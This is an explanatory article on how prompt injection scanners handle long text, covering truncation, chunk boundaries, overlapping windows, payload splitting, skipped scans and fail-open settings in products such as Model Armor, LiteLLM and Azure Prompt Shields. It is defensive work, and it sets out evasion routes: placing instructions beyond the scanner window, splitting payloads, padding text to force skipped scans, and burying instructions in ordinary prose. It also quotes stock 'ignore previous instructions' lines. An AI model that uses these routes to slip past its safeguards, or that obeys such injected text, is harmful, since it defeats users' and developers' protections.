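# Prompt injection scanning of long and divided text: truncation, chunk boundaries and payload splitting

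## What does an injection scanner do, and why does it read long text in pieces?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. Many applications screen for such text with a scanner, which is a classifier that scores incoming text before the main model (the protected model) reads it. Scanners are usually small and can score only a page or so in one pass, while protected models accept thousands of pages. The way an application handles text that is too long for the scanner therefore determines which injections the scanner can catch.

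Prompt injection is possible because an application joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any page or email it has fetched into one run of text for the language model. Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that the model cannot tell from position alone which sentences are instructions and which are data.

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to compare kettles, and a shop's page contains a sentence telling the assistant to recommend one kettle over all others. (This example adapts one from Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), the documentation for the company's first scanner.) If the assistant complies, the injection has worked. This is indirect injection, because the instruction arrives inside a document. In direct injection, the user types the instruction, for instance by telling a chatbot to ignore its guardrails. SC Media reports that OWASP, which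 publishes security guidance, now makes much the same distinction. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) instead uses the term "direct jailbreaks" and reserves "injection" for third-party text. Most of the trouble with long text comes from indirect injection, since few users type thirty pages but many web pages are that long.

### From text to verdict

The scanner first splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads, each about four characters of English. The classifier processes the tokens and produces one raw number for each of its labels, typically "benign" and "malicious". A standard function, the softmax, converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability of "malicious" serves as the score. With b and m for the two raw numbers:

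score = exp(m) / (exp(m) + exp(b))

The application blocks text that scores at or above a threshold, usually 0.5 by default, and passes the rest. On Meta's developer page for the current version of the scanner, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a two-word greeting scores 0.001 and a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000.

An agent is a model that calls tools, such as an email search or a web browser, and acts on what they return. The scanner sits between the tools and the model and checks every tool output. According to Liu, when the scanner flags an output, the application usually either drops it or halts the task and asks a human. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this type, which Meta runs in production. Prompt Guard 2 is one of its three main guardrails.

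### Threshold and error rates

Two rates describe a scanner's performance at a given threshold. The true-positive rate, which some documentation calls recall, is the share of malicious items the scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

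Raising a scanner's threshold to reduce false alarms can make it miss most injections. Liu tested PIGuard, an open scanner from 2025, on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent doing banking, travel and office tasks. At the default threshold, PIGuard flagged 73.1% of the injected outputs and 20.0% of the harmless ones. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught just 2.1% of the injected ones. PIGuard gave one harmless output, a banking tool's confirmation of a password change, the maximum score of 1.00, so almost no threshold would have prevented that false alarm.

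Because injections are rare in ordinary traffic, even a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than it catches injections. Suppose one tool output in a thousand contains an injection, and a scanner catches 70% of injections at that rate. Out of 100,000 outputs, it catches 70 of the 100 injected ones and raises about 1,000 false alarms, roughly fourteen for every injection caught. In an agent, a single false alarm can stop the user's whole task. ProtectAI v2, another open scanner, flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs in Liu's test, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

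Detection rates also depend heavily on features of the text other than its length. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, which covers both sizes of the scanner, reports that the larger one catches 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on a private English benchmark of direct jailbreaks. Liu tested the larger model at the same false-positive rate and got 69.4% on AgentDojo and 10.4% on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code.

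This may be partly because Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to label text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Its predecessor had a separate "injection" label for out-of-place commands, which Meta dropped after finding the objective too broad to be useful. The shop's sentence about the kettle doesn't explicitly override anything, so Prompt Guard 2 might well pass it even after reading every word. A test of how length and division affect detection therefore has to start with an instruction that the scanner catches when that instruction is scored alone.

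### Why scanners are small

Checking everything slows an agent down, because it has to wait for each scan to finish before it can continue. When Liu replayed the tool calls that solve 97 AgentDojo tasks, they produced 339 outputs, which means about three and a half scans per task.

A small classifier makes this delay negligible. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), a paper on choosing between detectors case by case, reports under a millisecond for keyword rules and about 10 milliseconds for a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, an open-source Microsoft model that many scanners start from. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) compares two models on one graphics card, reporting 11.6 milliseconds per prompt for a DeBERTa scanner with 184 million parameters and 387.4 for Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion. Simpler designs need no graphics card. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) processes a 2,000-word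 document in under 10 milliseconds on a laptop. Meta reports slower times for Prompt Guard 2, 92.4 milliseconds for the larger version and 19.3 for the smaller, each for a full 512 tokens on a data-centre chip. These figures come from different hardware and input lengths, so they support only a rough ordering, but the gap between a classifier and an 8-billion-parameter model is wide enough to hold despite those differences.

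A scanner also costs less to use than a language model, though the difference is modest when the language model is a cheap one. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* page lists the smaller scanner at $0.03 per million tokens on its hosting service. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 250 times as much, but its Claude Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10.

Small models tend to have short reading limits. DeBERTa belongs to the BERT family of models, which conventionally take at most 512 tokens, and a scanner fine-tuned from it normally keeps that limit. Reading long text in pieces also reduces computation. In models of this type, every token attends to every other, so the work of attention grows with the square of the text's length. One pass over 10,000 tokens involves 100 million pairs of tokens, while twenty passes over pieces of up to 512 tokens involve about 5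 million in total.

A scanner window is the largest number of tokens a scanner can score in one pass. Of the fifteen scanners that Liu tested, ten have a window of 512 tokens, one has 1,024, and four, all from 2025 or 2026, have 2,048. The models they protect accept much longer input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, about 1,800 times the most common scanner window, and Anthropic lists a million-token context for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a rule of thumb of about 500 pages for 200,000 tokens, which makes 512 tokens about a page and a quarter.

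Prompt Guard 2 has a 512-token window, so Meta's documentation recommends splitting longer prompts into segments, or chunks, and scanning them in parallel to find a violation anywhere in the text. Meta gave the same advice for the first Prompt Guard in 2024. Scanning in parallel matters for speed, because twenty chunks scored one after another, at 92.4 milliseconds each, would take almost two seconds. Each chunk receives its own score, and in the simplest arrangement the application blocks the whole text if any chunk reaches the threshold. Splitting and scanning is a fair standard case for how a careful application treats long text, because Prompt Guard is widely known and its advice is easy to follow.

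### A 10,000-token page and three ways to miss an instruction

Suppose an agent fetches a web page of 10,000 tokens, about 25 printed pages, in which an attacker has placed a 40-token instruction (0.4% of the text). The protected model reads the whole page at once, but the scanner has a 512-token window. The scanner reliably flags the instruction when it scores those 40 tokens alone.

| Model | Role | Tokens in one pass | Share of the page |
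|---|---|---|---|
| Semalith v1.4 | scanner | 256 | 2.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | scanner | 512 | 5.1% |
| Sheltron | scanner | 1,024 | 10.2% |
| Wolf Defender, Horizon-Labs | scanner | 2,048 | 20.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | protected model | 922,000 | all |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | protected model | 1,000,000 | all |

The instruction may never reach the scanner. If the application hands over the page without splitting it, the software around the classifier commonly truncates the text, keeping the first 512 tokens and discarding the other 9,488. An instruction that starts at token 6,000 then has no effect on the score, however blatant its wording. The scanner returns a low score, which is correct for the text it read, and the application passes the whole page to the protected model, including the unscanned instruction.

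An application that follows Meta's advice avoids this by cutting the page into twenty chunks, nineteen of 512 tokens and a last one of 272 (leaving aside the few positions a classifier reserves for its own markers), and scoring them all. But a chunk boundary can split the instruction, which may cause the scanner to miss it. The tenth chunk ends at token 5,120. If the instruction runs from token 5,101 to token 5,140, the tenth chunk holds its first twenty tokens and the eleventh holds the rest, each half among nearly 500 tokens of ordinary prose. This can happen by chance, even if the attacker has never heard of the scanner. The scanner may still catch the instruction, because half of it may score above the threshold if the telling words fall on the same side of the boundary.

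In payload splitting, the attacker divides an instruction into parts that look harmless alone, say four parts of ten tokens each, and places them thousands of tokens apart, relying on the protected model to put them together. No 512-token stretch of the page contains the whole instruction, wherever the chunk boundaries fall, so a scanner can score every token on the page without ever processing the whole instruction at once. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Overflow*, tested an attack of this kind against several common scanners.

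Getting past the scanner is only half of what an attacker needs, because the protected model must also act on the text. Meta made this a selling point of its first scanner: an attack has to beat both the filter and the language model, and elaborate prompts written to overcome the model's own training tend to be easier for a small classifier to spot. The chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(scanner passes the text) × P(model acts on it, given that it passed)

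If a scanner passes 30% of injected pages and the model acts on 10% of those, 3% of attempts succeed. A change that raises the first rate may not raise the second. Splitting an instruction into smaller parts should make it easier to get past the scanner, but the protected model then has more to reassemble, and it won't carry out the instruction unless it connects the parts.

Experiments therefore report two quantities. A bypass rate measures only the scanner. Testers take malicious inputs that the scanner catches when each is scanned alone, rearrange them, and record the share that then pass. An attack success rate measures the whole chain, including what the agent does. *PromptArmor* (2025), a paper on another injection defence, uses a strict version of this measure on AgentDojo, counting an attack only if the agent carries out every step of the injected task.

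## What happens to text beyond the scanner's limit?

When a text is longer than the scanner window, the software around the scanner can score only the beginning, score the beginning and the end, return an error, report that it skipped the scan, or refuse the input so that the protected model never receives it. It can also split the text into chunks, which the next section covers. If a developer's code handles only two outcomes, "flagged" and "not flagged", some of these behaviours will let an unscanned instruction through unnoticed, while others will stop the task.

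### Scoring only the beginning

Truncation is easy to overlook because the code, which handles only two outcomes, receives "not flagged", and the score doesn't show that the scanner skipped most of the text.

A 512-token window covers about 5% of the 10,000-token page, and the chance that it holds the whole of the 40-token instruction is slightly lower. An instruction of k tokens can start at n − k + 1 positions in a text of n tokens, and from w − k + 1 of those it fits entirely inside the first w tokens. If every starting position is equally likely:

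P(scanner reads it whole) = (w − k + 1) / (n − k + 1) = 473 / 9,961 ≈ 4.7%

Suppose a 10,000-token document contains a 40-token injected instruction, and the scanner reads only the first 512 tokens. The instruction can start at any of 9,961 positions. The scanner reads all of it at 473 of these positions (4.7%), part of it at 39, and none of it at the remaining 9,449 (about 95%). Quadrupling the window to 2,048 tokens raises the share of positions at which the scanner reads the whole instruction from 4.7% to 20.2%.

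The assumption of random placement favors the scanner. An attacker who controls the whole page can start the instruction after token 512, where the scanner has no chance of reading it. An attacker who controls only a product review or comment has less choice, but these usually come after the main text, so the instruction may well fall beyond the window anyway.

Liu tested fifteen open scanners, running each one as its developers document it, and eleven truncated text that exceeded their limit.

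| Scanners | Window (tokens) | Part of a longer text they score |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, v2 and v2-small; JasperLS; TestSavant-L; PIGuard; Prismor | 512 | first 512 tokens |
| Qualifire Sentinel; Sentinel v2; Wolf Defender; Horizon-Labs | 2,048 | first 2,048 tokens |
| Prompt Guard 1; Prompt Guard 2 (both sizes) | 512 | all of it, in segments |
| Sheltron | 1,024 | all of it, in overlapping windows |

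The two scanners that caught the most AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate, Horizon-Labs (82.2%) and Wolf Defender (73.8%), both truncate their input. A team that chose its scanner from those results would therefore get one that ignores everything after token 2,048, unless the team split the text itself. This limit is hard to see from the detection rates. Liu cautions that real tool outputs, such as web pages and long documents, are messier than AgentDojo's.

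Truncation can also stop a scanner from working at all. Prismor, a small generative model, receives the text inside a template that ends with a marker for it to answer. The method in its documentation truncates the whole template at 512 tokens, which removes the marker when the text is long. Liu truncated only the text, which kept the marker in place.

Larger models can also receive truncated text. Liu also used two general-purpose language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to judge whether a tool output contained an injection. Both can read much longer input, but Liu gave them only the first 6,000 characters of each output, or about 1,500 tokens. That would be 15% of the page in the running example.

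### An early report about long text

The security company Protect AI publishes its scanners on Hugging Face. A user there named gabrieleai reported, in *Long text is systematically not detected*, that almost any Wikipedia article followed by an injection would pass. The example was four paragraphs about Wikimedia Commons followed by one line telling the model to ignore its instructions and return some code.

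The maintainers replied that one reason was the limited context length of BERT models. They planned to try longer windows, but thought it better to handle the problem when running the scanner, by truncating in different ways.

The limit probably doesn't explain that example, though. The four paragraphs and the injected line total fewer than 300 words, which should fit within 512 tokens. If so, the scanner processed the instruction and still gave the text a low score, perhaps because a dozen suspicious words had little weight against more than 270 ordinary ones. In that case, a longer window would not have helped, but scoring smaller pieces might have. The report is a single user's observation and gives no detection rates, but it suggests that a scanner can miss an injection in long text even when the text is within the scanner's limit.

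Protect AI's own toolkit, LLM Guard, moved towards scanning text in smaller pieces. In November 2023, its *Changelog* listed under "Fixed" that long prompts were now truncated to the model's maximum length, presumably because they had been causing errors. If so, the fix removed a visible error but left text beyond the limit unscanned, with no sign of the failure. A later version let the injection scanner score text sentence by sentence, which Protect AI described as more accurate but slower, and a release in April 2024 added more ways of dividing the text.

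Developers still had to choose one of these settings. The sample code in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* uses "full", which treats the prompt as one piece. According to a note below it, changing the setting might improve accuracy on longer prompts. Anyone who copied the sample without reading the note got the weaker behaviour. Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard* that Protect AI has since stopped maintaining the toolkit and its models. Developers can still install the package.

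### Scoring the beginning and the end

A scanner can make a second pass over the end of the text. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a guard that does this for a different job. It scores the protected model's output token by token, so that an application can stop a response once it turns harmful. They trained the guard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For a longer response, they score one window at the start and one at the end, and keep the higher score for each token where the two overlap.

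The same reasoning applies to injection scanners. If a guard scores only the beginning of a text, an attacker can put the payload after long filler, and if it scores only the end, the attacker can put the payload first. The filler attack had worked against an earlier model in the same series.

Two windows, one at each end of the text, cover any text up to twice the window length. In longer text, they miss a section in the middle that grows with the text's length. On the 10,000-token page, two 512-token windows cover 1,024 tokens and miss 8,976. The chance that a randomly placed instruction falls entirely inside a window rises from 4.7% with one window to 9.5% with two. Two 2,048-token windows raise that chance to 40.3% but still miss 5,904 tokens.

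Head-and-tail scoring doesn't help against an attacker who knows the rule and writes into the unscanned middle. Much third-party text is in the middle anyway. On a shop's page, for example, the reviews come between the product description and the footer. Code that handles only two outcomes can't detect the gap, because it receives "not flagged", as it does after plain truncation. Head-and-tail scoring therefore works well for text somewhat longer than the window, where it leaves no gap, but poorly for text many times longer.

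### Errors and skipped scans

Some scanners return an error on overlong text instead of a score. The two-outcome code has no branch for errors, so the result depends on how the rest of the program handles them. If an error halts the program, the page never reaches the protected model. But developers often wrap calls to outside services in a general error handler so that an outage doesn't take down the application. If the handler logs the error and continues, the model receives the page unscanned.

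A published limit at least lets the developer check a text's length before scanning it. Lakera (2023), which sells scanning as an online service, introduced a limit of 8,191 tokens per prompt and told customers to split longer inputs into chunks and send them in parallel requests. Lakera measured the limit with OpenAI's standard tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers differ in how many tokens they count in the same text, so a developer who uses another one may misjudge which inputs are too long.

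A skip is a third possible result, alongside "match" and "no match". Code written for only those two results will pass a skipped page if it blocks only on "match", but will block the page if it passes only on "no match". Both versions behave identically on short text, so ordinary testing won't show which one the application has.

### How Google's limits changed

Google Cloud's Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses, now reports overlong text, which it previously did not. The dates come from Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. The first result comes from older documentation and the last from current documentation.

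| Date | Limit of the injection filter (tokens) | Result on longer text when the filter finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | 2,000 | no error |
| 28 July 2025 | 10,000 | SKIP_DETECTION |
| 25 August 2026 | 65,536 | EXECUTION_SKIPPED |

Under the first arrangement, Google Cloud warned in its documentation that detection would be less accurate beyond the limit and that the service would return no error. For the two-outcome code, this amounted to silent truncation, because the application could not detect from the response that the example page was five times too long.

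In July 2025 Google raised the limit to 10,000 tokens and added the skip result. The page in the running example would just fit within that limit. The later name for the skip result, EXECUTION_SKIPPED, appeared before Google raised the limit again in August 2026. Code that looked only for the earlier name would have missed it.

The present limit of 65,536 tokens is about 160 printed pages, which covers most web pages and emails. But it is only 7% of the longest input that GPT-6 Astra accepts, so an agent that loads a large report or a code repository can exceed it. Google exempts one mode from the limit, in which an application streams text to Model Armor in real time.

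If the injection filter in Google Cloud's Model Armor finds something, the service normally returns MATCH_FOUND, even when the text is over the length limit. It returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED only if the text is over the limit and the filter found nothing. The filter must therefore read at least part of an overlong text. Google's page on limits doesn't specify which part, though it does say that Model Armor checks the first 256 links. A developer should act on a match in an overlong text, and should treat a skip result as meaning that an unknown share of the text went unchecked.

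One exception to this rule turns a detection into a skip. Since September 2026, customers have been able to write exclusion rules, which list words and patterns that the injection filter should not flag. Model Armor applies these rules to only the first 0.5 MB of text, or about 130,000 tokens. If the filter finds a match in a longer text and no rule excuses it within that first part, Model Armor returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED, because it can't rule out that a later passage would have excused the match. Google presents this as the safe choice, and it is safe if the application blocks skipped text. An application that passes skipped text will let through a document in which the filter did find an injection. An accompanying message gives the reason for the skip, so code that checks the message can distinguish this case from an ordinary skip.

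Model Armor has a separate limit for files. Since September 2025, it has skipped any file above 4 MB. Plain English text would need about a million tokens to reach that size, but photographs can push a PDF with a single page of text over the limit. That PDF would go unscanned even if its text fit easily within the token limit.

### Why the overall verdict can mislead

Even a developer who knows about skip results can miss them by reading only the overall verdict. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the reference page for Model Armor's response format, lists only two values in use for that field, MATCH_FOUND and NO_MATCH_FOUND. It defines the second to mean that the input passed all filters.

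The response reports skips separately from the overall verdict. One field shows whether all, some or none of the filters ran, and each filter also has its own execution state, which can be EXECUTION_SKIPPED. If the injection filter skips an overlong page and no other filter matches, the overall verdict has to be NO_MATCH_FOUND, because no other value fits. Both versions of the two-outcome code would then pass the page, including the stricter one that lets text through only on "no match".

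Anyone who can make a document long enough can cause a filter to be skipped. The reference page also attributes skipped filters to server errors or permission problems and doesn't mention length, so a developer who read only that page might expect skips to be rare accidents.

Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, advises developers to read the extra fields. Its *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* treats partial and failed runs as indeterminate rather than clean. Developers therefore have to write a third branch for indeterminate results and decide what it does.

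Libraries between the developer and the scanner can hide that a scan was skipped. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, offers a wrapper for Model Armor that reduces each scan result to safe or unsafe and raises an error if it is unsafe. The wrapper has to treat a skipped scan as one or the other, so developers should find out which before relying on it for long text.

### Failing open and failing closed

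When the scan doesn't work, the third branch can either fail open, which means the system lets the text through, or fail closed, which means it blocks the text.

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an application's requests to many models, supports both. By default it fails closed on attachments that Model Armor can't scan. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, if a user attaches a 5 MB report, the gateway blocks the request and returns an error giving the file's size and the 4 MB limit. The protected model never receives the report, and the user has to supply a smaller file. Because the application gets a failed request, it makes no difference that the developer wrote code for only two outcomes.

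A developer can reverse this by setting `fail_on_error` to false, and the same 5 MB report then reaches the model unscanned. The setting also applies to results from tools that the model calls through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to other software. If a tool result is too large for Model Armor to scan fully, LiteLLM treats it as an error and withholds it by default. The ambiguity of the skip result therefore no longer matters, because LiteLLM handles text that is too long the same way it handles a scanner that is down.

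The closed default doesn't cover everything. LiteLLM scans only the text of a tool result, and passes on images and audio as they are.

It also blocks some ordinary use. Many applications attach a file by sending a link or an identifier instead of the file itself, as Google recommends for its Vertex AI platform. LiteLLM never receives the contents of such a file, so it can't scan them and blocks the request. Its developers added a narrower setting that lets links and identifiers through but still blocks oversized documents and requests where Model Armor itself fails.

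Other products may let text through when the scan fails. Promptfoo notes that, according to Google's documentation, Vertex AI can skip the Model Armor check and continue if the service is unavailable. A normal reply from the model therefore doesn't prove that any scan took place. The default in TrueFoundry, another gateway, is named `enforce_but_ignore_on_error`, which suggests that it blocks flagged text but lets requests through when the check fails. If overlong text counts as an error there, the gateway would presumably let it through.

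The names of settings can also mislead. In LangChain's wrapper, `fail_open` lets prompts through even when Model Armor has flagged them as unsafe, not only when scanning fails. A developer who turned it on to survive outages would also switch off the blocking.

Failing closed mostly harms honest users. A legal assistant that fails closed at 65,536 tokens would reject every 200-page contract, though hardly any of them contain an injection. An attacker who can add enough text to a page can also push it over the limit and stop the task. Still, if the agent can send money or email, a stopped task does less damage than a hijacked one. For a tool that only summarises documents for a person to read, a developer might reasonably fail open and warn the reader that the scan was incomplete.

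Developers can often avoid the choice by counting tokens before the scan and splitting any text that is too long, as Lakera told its customers to do in 2023.

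## What do chunking and overlapping windows fix?

Splitting a long text into chunks lets the scanner score every token, including those that truncation would have dropped. A chunk boundary can cut an instruction in two, but this is a smaller problem than truncation. If the chunks overlap, every instruction up to a certain length, which a developer can calculate in advance, appears whole in at least one chunk. Neither measure helps when the scanner gives a whole instruction a low score, which is common when the instruction is inside an ordinary document.

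### The sliding-window procedure

The developer chooses a window length W, no greater than the scanner's limit, and a stride S. The first window covers the first W tokens, and each later window starts S tokens after the start of the previous one, until a window reaches the end of the text. If S equals W, the windows sit end to end. If S is smaller, each window shares W − S tokens with the next.

The scanner scores each window separately, and the application gives the whole text the highest of those scores. This step is called max pooling:

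score(text) = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Max pooling uses the highest window score as the score for the whole text, so one window that reaches the threshold is enough to block it. Liu used max pooling for Sheltron and the Prompt Guard models, the scanners in that test that don't truncate. Zhou and colleagues treat splitting text into fixed-length segments and max pooling their scores as standard practice.

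For a text of N tokens, where N is greater than W, the number of windows is:

n = ceil((N − W) / S) + 1

Here "ceil" means rounding up. The first window covers W tokens, and each later window adds up to S new ones until the remaining N − W are covered. On the 10,000-token page, 9,488 tokens remain after the first 512-token window. Covering them takes 19 more windows if they are laid end to end, for a total of 20. With a stride of 256, it takes 38 more, for a total of 39.

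### How long an instruction can be

Suppose an instruction of k tokens starts somewhere on the page. Window starts are S tokens apart, so the nearest one at or before the instruction is at most S − 1 tokens back. That window therefore has at least W − (S − 1) tokens left, counting from the instruction's first token. The instruction is sure to fit if:

k ≤ W − S + 1

The last window always reaches the end of the text, so the rule holds there too. With 512-token windows and a stride of 256, any unbroken instruction of up to 257 tokens fits entirely within at least one window, wherever it starts. With no overlap, a boundary can cut any instruction longer than one token.

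How often this happens by chance depends on the instruction's length. A 40-token instruction can start at any of 512 offsets within a chunk. It fits at 473 of them and crosses the boundary at the other 39, or 7.6%. More generally, if every offset is equally likely:

P(no window holds it whole) = max(0, k − (W − S + 1)) / S

| Stride (512-token windows) | Windows on the page | Longest instruction always whole (tokens) | Chance of cutting a 40-token instruction | Chance of cutting a 300-token instruction |
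|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20 | 1 | 7.6% | 58.4% |
| 384 | 26 | 129 | 0% | 44.5% |
| 256 | 39 | 257 | 0% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 76 | 385 | 0% | 0% |

For short instructions that land at random, chunking provides most of the benefit and overlap adds a little. Truncating the page at 512 tokens hides at least part of the 40-token instruction about 95% of the time, while chunking without overlap splits it 7.6% of the time. If the scanner caught half of the split instructions, overlap would prevent a miss in fewer than 4% of pages.

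The 7.6% figure doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the page and knows the chunk length, because that attacker can choose where the instruction falls. Overlap helps more against this attacker, because any instruction within the guaranteed length appears whole in at least one window, wherever it is placed. Overlap can also help the scanner catch longer instructions. With a stride of 256, at least one window contains the first 257 tokens of a 300-token instruction, which may well be enough for the scanner to flag it.

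Halving the stride from 512 to 256 keeps all the original windows and adds new ones between them. Under max pooling, the text's score can therefore only stay the same or rise, so the scanner loses no detections. However, each extra window takes compute to score and could raise a false alarm.

The guarantee covers only an instruction written in one continuous piece. If an attacker splits a payload and spreads the pieces over more text than one window holds, no window will contain them all, whatever the stride.

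### Overlap in documented products

The networking company F5 offers an injection scanner, built with Meta's Llama, for its AI gateway. F5's *Prompt Guard* gives a default chunk size of 512 tokens and a default overlap of half the chunk, which matches the 257-token row of the table. F5 says that if an injection falls at the edge of one chunk, the overlap will let the next chunk capture it. This is true for instructions of up to 257 tokens if "capture" means that a chunk contains the whole instruction, but the scanner may still fail to flag it.

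Customers can set the overlap to any length from zero tokens up to one token less than the chunk size. At the maximum, each window starts one token after the previous one, so the example page would need 9,489 windows. F5 warns that too much overlap means processing the same tokens repeatedly, perhaps with no gain in accuracy. The company labels this scanner experimental and advises against using it in production.

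Sheltron, a scanner with 68 million parameters, has a longer window of 1,024 tokens. For inputs that exceed this, its developers recommend using a stride of 768 tokens and taking the maximum score across windows. The overlap is again 256 tokens, so the formula gives the same 257-token guarantee, but the example page needs 13 windows instead of 39. A longer window can protect chunk boundaries equally well with far fewer passes, though each pass takes more computation.

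In practice, the longest instruction sure to fit in one Sheltron window is slightly shorter. The sample code in Sheltron's documentation adds eight markers to each input, which leaves room for 1,016 tokens of text, so the limit is 249 tokens if the stride counts only text tokens. The sample code also scores just one input, so developers have to write the windowing themselves. Meta's advice on splitting long prompts for *Prompt Guard* doesn't specify an overlap, so developers have to choose that too.

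### How gateways handle Azure's character limit

Azure Prompt Shields, Microsoft's scanning service, returns an error for text over its length limit. *Prompt Shields*, a page from the service's 2024 preview, gives a maximum of 10,000 characters per call for user prompts and the same for documents. At four characters per token, that is about 2,500 tokens, or a quarter of the example page. Several gateways now split longer text automatically so that their customers don't get the error.

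LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes splitting text at word boundaries. The gateway sends each chunk to Azure separately and blocks the request once Azure flags one, without sending the rest. Splitting this way keeps words whole, but it can still lose context, despite LiteLLM's claim that it doesn't. A cut between two words can leave the verb of an instruction in one chunk and its object in the next, and LiteLLM mentions no overlap that would put both in the same chunk.

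Such a cut is less likely here than with a 512-token scanner because longer chunks mean fewer boundaries. A 40-token instruction is about 160 characters long, so a randomly placed boundary has roughly a 159 in 10,000 (1.6%) chance of falling inside it.

API7's AISIX gateway also splits text at 10,000 characters. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* says the gateway never truncates content and checks every chunk, however many there are. TrueFoundry's gateway limits each request to 9,500 characters because it and Azure count characters differently, and the margin prevents unexpected errors. Lakera's customers had the same problem with tokenizers.

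Splitting also means a scan can fail on some chunks and succeed on others. In TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*, if Azure detects an attack in one chunk and returns an error for another, the gateway blocks the request regardless of its error settings. If Azure finds nothing in the chunks it scans but one call times out, the result depends on those settings. A gateway configured to ignore errors would presumably pass the whole text, including the chunk Azure never scored. TrueFoundry retries calls up to twice when Azure is overloaded, but doesn't retry timeouts.

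### Cutting at natural boundaries

TrueFoundry splits text at a paragraph break if it can, then tries a new line, a sentence end and a gap between words, in that order. The break must leave the chunk at least half full (about 4,750 characters). If TrueFoundry finds no such break, it cuts at an arbitrary character. The chunks never overlap, so Azure scans each character exactly once.

Cutting at sentence or paragraph breaks works well for a single-sentence instruction in ordinary prose. Half a chunk of prose contains dozens of sentence ends and usually several paragraph breaks, so the gateway rarely needs to cut inside a sentence. Each chunk also reads like normal text, whereas a fixed-length cut can start a chunk mid-clause. The method needs no extra windows, which saves money when each chunk requires a paid call to an outside service.

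The gateway cuts between sentences where it can, which is less reliable for an instruction that runs over several of them. One paragraph might tell the assistant that a new procedure applies, and the next might tell it to forward the user's messages. If the cut falls between the paragraphs, each chunk contains only half of the instruction. An attacker who writes the text also chooses where its paragraphs end, and so has some influence over where the cuts fall.

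Some text has few useful breaks. A long table row or a compressed block of code may contain no sentence ends. In text copied from an old email or a PDF, lines often end in the middle of a sentence. TrueFoundry prefers to split at new lines rather than sentence ends, so in such text it could cut a sentence it would otherwise have kept whole.

Overlap avoids these problems because its guarantee depends only on token counts, not on punctuation. A developer could also combine the two methods by cutting at sentence ends and repeating the last few sentences of each chunk at the start of the next. This would keep the chunks readable, and an instruction of several sentences would appear whole in at least one chunk if it were no longer than the repeated part.

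### Instructions the scanner reads whole and still misses

A scanner may score an instruction lower when ordinary text surrounds it. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. The test used instructions with harmful wording and innocently worded ones that still overrode what the model was supposed to do, such as an order to reply in another language. Biswas scored each instruction alone and then inside the same set of host documents. The table gives the mean score, where 1 means certainly malicious.

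| Scanner | Wording of the instruction | Alone | Inside a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | innocent | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| ProtectAI v2 | harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | innocent | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | innocent | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | harmful | 0.056 | 0.012 |

ProtectAI v2's mean score for innocently worded instructions fell by a factor of more than seven when a document surrounded them. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored these instructions near zero even when they stood alone, so the surrounding document hardly explains why it missed them. Its low scores fit Meta's decision to train it only on explicit attempts to override earlier instructions.

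Biswas also measured how often the scanners missed such instructions in documents, which mean scores do not show. With each scanner's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69.3% of the innocently worded instructions, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 96.7%. At that threshold, ProtectAI v2 also flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents. When Biswas raised its threshold until it flagged only 1% of those documents, it missed 99.3% of the instructions.

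Adding a document also makes the input longer, so length alone might have lowered the scores. To test this, Biswas surrounded innocently worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI v2's mean score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so ordinary prose rather than extra length lowered this scanner's score. Prompt Guard 2's score stayed near zero throughout.

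Overlap could not have changed these results, because every document with an embedded instruction was at most 206 tokens long and fit in a single window of each scanner. The same effect may explain why Protect AI's scanner missed the injected line in gabrieleai's Wikimedia example.

The explanation is still tentative. Biswas labels this part of the study exploratory because the idea came from looking at the main results, and calls for replication on other scanners and data. The host documents in the main tests all came from one benchmark, BIPIA, and the injected instruction was always at the end. The clearest drop appeared in only one of the three scanners.

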